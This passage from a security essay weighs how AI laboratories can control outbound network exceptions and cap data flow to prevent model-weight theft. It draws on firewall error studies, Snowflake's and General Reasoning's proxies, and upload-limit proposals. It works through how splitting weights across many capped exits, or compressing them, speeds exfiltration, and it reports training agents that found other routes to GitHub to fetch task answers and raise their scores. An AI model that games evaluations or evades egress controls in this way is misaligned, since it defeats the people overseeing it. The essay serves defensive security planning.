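Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of exceptions would help an attacker, as an inventory of military guards would. Publishing only the number of exceptions and the share past their expiry date would reveal much less.

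The total number of exceptions could easily mislead. Suppose one laboratory allows all outbound traffic except to 20 banned sites, while another blocks everything and grants 300 exceptions. The first has no exceptions but is far more exposed. A laboratory that switches to blocking by default will therefore seem to gain hundreds of exceptions as its security improves. The size of each exception matters too, since one may cover a single server and another every machine in a data center. Outsiders would need to know at least what each exception covers, how much data it allows and when somebody last reviewed it.

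*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety policies, concluded that without more specific commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have "limited basis" for judging whether current practices are adequate. It also found that most companies had no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions.

A few outsiders have since gained more access. METR, an independent evaluation organization, has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents for at least eight weeks and interview employees. METR is also one of the four organizations in OpenAI's pilot. These reviewers may learn how the companies manage their exceptions, but their main subject is how the models behave and are overseen.

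OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A list of open exits, with an owner and an expiry date for each, would fit naturally into this documentation, but OpenAI has not published one.

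## How far the military experience applies to AI laboratories

A laboratory that blocks outbound traffic by default and then approves connections one at a time is in roughly the position the Pentagon was in when each command bought its own guard. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, already treats the two problems as related, listing guards alongside firewalls and gateways as "managed interfaces" and describing the prevention of data theft as closely associated with cross-domain solutions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, reproduces that text.

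The argument from the military's experience runs as follows:

1. Exceptions that an organization grants one at a time accumulate.
2. Each exception needs its own approval, rules and upkeep, and adds exposure.
3. Nobody sees the total.
4. A few shared exits cost less and expose less than many separate ones.

A laboratory should therefore route its outbound flows through a few shared, centrally recorded exits. This conclusion depends on premise 4, which is easy to leave out. Without it, shared exits could still be worse than separate ones, even if separate exits are expensive and badly recorded.

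### Whether exceptions accumulate

Laboratories have not published counts, so the best measurement comes from a neighboring field, computer security. Security teams use detection rules to search computer logs for signs of an attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst adds an exclusion that stops it from raising alerts in that situation. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracked these exclusions through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions stayed in force for at least three years.

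Dhananjeyan and Kumaran attribute the imbalance to how responsibilities are assigned. Someone has the task of adding an exclusion as soon as false alarms arrive, but nobody is responsible for the work needed to remove one, which includes finding out what it was for, whether the reason still holds and what now depends on it. Exclusions also lasted about as long in rules that were the only defense against a given attack technique as in other rules, so maintainers don't seem to have been removing the dangerous ones first.

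Egress exceptions create the same incentives. A researcher whose job cannot reach a server has a good reason to ask for an exception, but an exception that is no longer needed doesn't stop anyone from working, so there is less pressure to remove it. Unlike SigmaHQ's maintainers, who cannot see how other organizations use the rules, a laboratory can check its own proxy logs to see which exceptions still carry traffic.

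Accumulation is not necessarily a failure, though, because the concern is exceptions that nobody needs any more. A laboratory with three times as many projects may need three times as many connections, and the 86.7 percent figure doesn't show how many of the old exclusions were still justified.

Software can also remove permissions automatically. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company Snowflake controls outbound traffic from customers' programs. For each job, a central service compiles and signs a list of permitted destinations, which expires when the job ends. The system handles millions of jobs a day without leaving their permissions in place. But the customers' underlying rules presumably remain until somebody deletes them, so an outdated rule can keep producing outdated permissions. Expiry prevents accumulation only if it also makes a person reconsider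 the request. Exceptions therefore very likely accumulate by default, but a laboratory can design its systems to avoid much of this.

### What a single exception costs

A new guard needs equipment, a site test and several boards' approval, while an AI laboratory can add an egress exception by writing a line of text, without buying or certifying a device. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at General Reasoning, a company that trains groups of AI agents in isolated environments. A proxy checks each request against the environment's ordered list of rules, which allow or deny requests by host, path and type, then against presets for common software registries, and blocks everything else.

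An access rule that is easy to write can still be hard to get right. In some of General Reasoning's tasks, agents had to fix faults in public Go software. The preset for Go allowed access to the public registry, which also offers later versions of the same software with the fault fixed. Engineers had to block the project and its copies by name, in rules placed ahead of the preset. The same difficulty applies to outbound data, although these agents were fetching answers rather than sending out secrets. A destination that is harmless for one job may allow a leak in another, so somebody has to check each exception against the job it serves.

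An exception can also become too broad without anyone changing it. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), which draws on 3,363 real applications that run on cloud providers' servers, points out that providers introduce finer-grained permissions over time. A policy that was as narrow as possible when it was written may then allow more than it needs to. The owner has to narrow it, so the exception needs upkeep even though there is no machine to patch.

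Firewall rules resemble egress exceptions more closely than guards do, because they mostly permit or block connections without checking the content. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined rule sets from 37 corporate firewalls. Nine of 12 types of error appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had just a single error. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the study with a larger sample, a second manufacturer and a new list of errors.

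| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 | 84 |
| Period of collection | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Types of error checked | 12 | 36 |
| Errors predicted at complexity 1,000 | About 8 | 14 |
| Errors predicted at complexity 10,000 | About 11 | 22 |

The two studies measure complexity slightly differently. Both count rules and the network objects they refer to, and both give extra weight to firewalls that connect more networks. In each study, the more complex rule sets had more errors.

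The 2010 results for outbound traffic are the most relevant to laboratories. More than 80 percent of the firewalls let a wide range of internal machines send email directly to the outside, and more than 60 percent allowed outbound file-sharing services that rarely had a business use. More than 60 percent also had at least one rule that let some machines use any service at any destination. Newer firewall software did not reduce the number of errors.

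These figures are about two decades old, and the sample was not random, because the rule sets came from organizations willing to pay for an audit. Wool had also co-founded the company that sold the auditing software. The link between complexity and errors is partly arithmetic, since Wool counted each type of error at most once per firewall, and a longer rule set had more chances to trigger each type even if its administrators took equal care over every rule. The studies are therefore good evidence that more rules bring more kinds of mistake, but weaker evidence that complexity makes administrators careless.

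Newer work suggests that the problem has persisted but doesn't measure it as systematically. *Directed Security Policies* (2014) analyzes the firewall of one research group at the Technical University of Munich, which had about 2,983 rules in November 2013, more than the largest rule set in Wool's first sample. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) covers several real rule sets, including the main firewall of a medium-sized company, and reports that manual inspection of one simplified rule set revealed several errors. *A Survey on Enterprise Network Security* (2023) still describes corporate firewalls as often improperly configured, and notes that administrators struggle to choose and adopt vendors' templates. The current error rate is unknown, and a leading AI laboratory may do much better than an ordinary company.

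Each exception still takes work, but unlike a guard, it requires little spending on equipment or formal approval. Most of the work is the judgment needed to write a narrow rule and revisit it later.

### Whether anybody sees the total

A laboratory that keeps its network rules in code can list every approved exception with a search. The US government needed a presidential order in 2022 to make its agencies compile a comparable list of guards. The claim that nobody sees the total is therefore much weaker for such a laboratory than it was for the military.

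But a list of approved exceptions omits the exits nobody approved, like the open connections in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. *The Potential of Erroneous Outbound Traffic Analysis to Unveil Silent Internal Anomalies* (Sordello, Wang and Huang, 2026) covers only those outbound connections that failed or produced an error on a university campus network. Even this small part of the traffic revealed compromised machines, faulty DNS clients and the remains of decommissioned systems, some of which had gone unnoticed for a long time. Sordello, Wang and Huang observe that outbound traffic has received less attention than inbound traffic.

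A laboratory should have fewer surprises than a campus, which has thousands of machines that its administrators don't control. Watching for failed connections still suits a laboratory well. On a network that blocks by default, repeated failures point to a machine that is trying to reach something its owner forgot about or an intruder wants. This method misses connections that succeed, so the NIST catalogue also calls for regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out. In 2025, Anthropic planned to automate more of its monitoring of whether its safeguards were working as required, which could also help keep a list of exits accurate.

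Even a complete list of exceptions may not show how much data they allow out in total. The risk to AI model weights depends on that total, which can be dangerous even if each exception has a sensible limit.

### Forty exits with the same cap

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests limiting the total data that leaves a laboratory's inference servers, the machines that run a model for its users. If the limit were low enough, even an attacker with full control of those servers could not get the weights out. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about a paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, gives the example of a processor whose only outgoing wire can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day, which is therefore the most anyone could steal in a day.

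The argument depends on there being only one wire. If a thief can use several exits at once:

time to copy the file = size of the file ÷ (number of exits × cap on each exit)

For an illustrative file of one terabyte (a trillion bytes), this gives:

| Exits | Cap on each exit | Combined flow | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 kilobytes per second | 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days |
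| 10 | 100 kilobytes per second | 1 megabyte per second | 12 days |
| 40 | 100 kilobytes per second | 4 megabytes per second | 2.9 days |
| 40 | 2.5 kilobytes per second | 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days |

With 40 exits at the original cap, each owner can truthfully tell a reviewer that the file would take almost four months to leak through that exit. But a thief who splits the file across all 40 needs less than three days, even though no single approval was a mistake and every cap works as intended. Adding capped exits therefore shortens the theft even when none is faulty, whereas adding military guards raises the chance that at least one is faulty.

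For the same reason, a cap on each machine gives limited protection to a service with customers. In the earlier example of a thousand machines, a single machine would need 400 days to leak the weights, but a thief who controlled all thousand could leak them in less than ten hours.

These times are upper bounds, because a thief may compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack. If the thief compresses the file to a quarter of its size, moving it out takes 29 days through the single exit and about 17 hours through the 40 exits together.

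A cap therefore has to bind the total flow out of the place where the weights are. A laboratory could enforce this in at least three ways:

- **One physical link.** All traffic leaves through hardware that cannot send faster than the cap. This is the simplest method to check, but all users have to share the one link.
- **Fixed shares.** Each of the 40 exits gets 2.5 kilobytes per second. No exit can borrow from an idle one, so much of the allowance goes to waste.
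- **A shared budget.** A cap of 100 kilobytes per second comes to 8.64 gigabytes a day. Each exit draws on a central counter, perhaps 10 megabytes at a time, and must stop sending if it cannot reach the counter. The 40 exits could then hold at most 400 megabytes of unspent allowance, about 5 percent of a day's budget. The counter itself becomes something that an attacker would want to control.

Whichever method a laboratory chooses, it must count every path, including DNS lookups, monitoring data, backups and administrators' connections. If it leaves out the route for checkpoints, the cap on everything else gives little protection.

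Thiergart and colleagues choose the physical link. Under their draft, systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights sit in a "weight enclave" inside one facility, and hardware caps the outbound flow of data. The draft bars direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Transfers too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, so no one has to raise it for them.

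Shared exits can lack a cap on total traffic. Snowflake's system sends traffic through shared proxies, but Sharma and colleagues report that it limits bandwidth for each computing node. This suits its main purpose of stopping one customer from crowding out another. A laboratory that copied the design to protect model weights would have central records but still have the problem in the table.

A tight cap on the total also makes theft easier to notice, because stolen data and normal traffic share the same allowance. If normal traffic uses 60 of the 100 kilobytes per second, a thief can use only 40 without slowing it down, and would need 289 days. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* made a similar point by asking whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours.

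The method works less well for servers that answer customers. The post estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, about 116 times what a cap of 100 kilobytes per second would allow. It also puts a leading model's weights at about one terabyte, so a cap loose enough to serve customers would let a thief copy them out in about a day. One reader thought 1 to 10 terabytes more reasonable for both the weights and each data center's daily output, which leaves the ratio much the same. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary outputs. A laboratory can improve the ratio by compressing the text or by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. A cap as tight as the one in the table is realistic for a research or training cluster, but not for a busy public service.

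### Shared exits or small rule sets

Wool's recommendation looks like the opposite of the military's. Wool argues in both studies that an organization that needs to connect another part of its network should install a dedicated firewall to protect only that part, rather than add more rules to its main firewall. If administrators cannot manage complex rule sets, routing every outbound flow through a few shared exits could produce the kind of rule set they misconfigure.

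The formula from the 2010 study predicts 22 types of error in a firewall of complexity 10,000 and 14 in a firewall of complexity 1,000. If ten small firewalls replaced the large one, each would have fewer types of error, but together they might have 140 errors to find and fix.

Which arrangement is safer depends on what the firewalls protect. Wool's advice is sound if each firewall protects a different part of the network, because an intruder who gets through one reaches only that part. But if all ten lead out of the same cluster of model weights, a thief can take the weights out through the weakest one. A laboratory can follow both pieces of advice by dividing its network into compartments and giving each as few exits as possible.

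Jobs can also share an exit without sharing one long list of rules. In Snowflake's system, many jobs use the same proxies, but the software checks each job only against its own short list. The node running the job and the proxy each make a check. Because the proxy verifies the central service's signature, an attacker who takes over a node cannot simply add a destination to the list. Sharma and colleagues, who work for Snowflake, report no observed violations that got past both checks, but they don't present this as a guarantee.

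Snowflake reduces the risk of outages by giving each job a pool of proxies in several data-center zones. If one proxy fails, its connections break and the programs reconnect through another. However, a flaw in the software that all the proxies run, or a stolen signing key, could still expose every job at once.

A few shared exits are therefore better than many separate ones when they all lead out of the same compartment and each job still has its own rules. The case for using one exit for an entire company is much weaker.

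### Differences that change the force of the warning

Inconsistent rules are the part of the military's experience that applies least to AI laboratories. Unlike the twelve sites in the earlier example, a laboratory has one owner and can change a rule everywhere in minutes, except on its cloud partners' networks. Central control also means that a mistaken change, or one made by an attacker with an administrator's account, can open every exit just as quickly.

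An AI laboratory should expect to accumulate more exceptions than the military had guards, because each exception costs less and is easier to add. A command had to find hundreds of thousands of dollars for a guard and then wait for approval, which must have put off some buyers. A researcher who needs only one line in a configuration file faces no similar obstacle. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a naming convention in mature detection rules that makes exclusions almost effortless to add but no easier to remove.

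Laboratories also mainly fear bulk theft, whereas a guard must judge whether a short message gives away a secret. For model weights, a cap on volume can replace most of the work that goes into a guard's rules, including format specifications, classification guides and human review. But the draft by Thiergart and colleagues also protects research, software and model outputs, which may be too small for a cap to stop. To protect these, a laboratory must judge the content of what leaves, as a guard does, but it lacks a guard's tools. Snowflake's system cannot inspect the contents of encrypted traffic, and General Reasoning's proxy can check the address and type of a request but not whether a permitted request contains a secret.

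The last difference is that the traffic comes from AI agents, which can try many routes in every session, although a supply officer may also look for a way around an inconvenient guard. Zarov and colleagues report that after engineers removed the answers from the software histories in one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub, a public code site. Those sessions scored an average of 0.58, against 0.05 for the others. When one route was blocked, agents often switched to another. These agents were in training and earned rewards for high scores, so agents in other settings may not search as hard. Even so, an unnecessarily broad exception is more likely to matter when thousands of automated sessions run behind it, and this seems the strongest reason for laboratories to take the warning seriously.

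### Military remedies and their price

A register of exceptions is the natural first step because the other remedies depend on it. Each entry needs an owner, a purpose, a destination, a data allowance and an expiry date. The military's records could stop matching its equipment, but a laboratory can generate the proxy's configuration from the register, so an unrecorded exception doesn't work. Before enforcing the register, the laboratory can use an audit mode like General Reasoning's, which logs what the proxy would have blocked but leaves the exits open. Once the register is enforced, anyone who can edit it can open an exit, so it needs strong protection.

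Expiry dates create work for staff. If a laboratory has 300 exceptions that each last 90 days, reviewers face about 1,200 renewals a year, or roughly five every working day. At 15 minutes each, that is about 300 hours. This workload is manageable, but reviewers who see the same requests every quarter may start to approve them without reading them. Longer periods for low-risk destinations would help, as would automatically removing exceptions that have carried no traffic for a month. An expiry date can also interrupt a long training run, so permissions for a single job should last until it ends.

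A shared default route, such as a proxy together with an internal copy of the common software registries, gives most teams what they need without separate exceptions. Its main drawback is that it concentrates risk, as a shared guard does. A laboratory must also choose whether the proxy decrypts traffic to inspect it. General Reasoning's proxy does, which allows narrow rules but means that an attacker who controls the proxy may be able to read passwords and data from many projects. Snowflake leaves the encryption intact and has coarser rules as a result. A middle option is to inspect only traffic to destinations that accept uploads.

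A senior member of the laboratory would have to sign any exemption from the default route, as a general does in the military's procedure. The signer should be responsible for the total data allowance and should see how much of it each request would use, because the owner of a single exit has no reason to add up the others. Waiting for a signature would slow researchers down, and it can reduce security if they respond by hiding traffic inside an already approved connection, where the register would not show it. A deadline of perhaps two working days for each decision, and emergency permissions that expire after 24 hours, would limit the delay.

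Reusable approvals would save the most time. Once reviewers have examined a software registry, other teams can use the same preset without a new review of the destination. But a mistake in a preset affects every team that uses it, and even a sound preset can be wrong for a particular job, as the Go registry shows. Reviewers therefore still have to check what data each new job can reach. The military's approval boards look at both networks that a guard joins for a similar reason.

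The cap on the total flow may be a greater burden than all the paperwork. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and speculate about carrying updates between sites on physical media once a day. The cap would hardly affect a laboratory that trains in a single building, but one that has already spread its training across distant data centers would have to change how it trains or allow a much larger flow between them.
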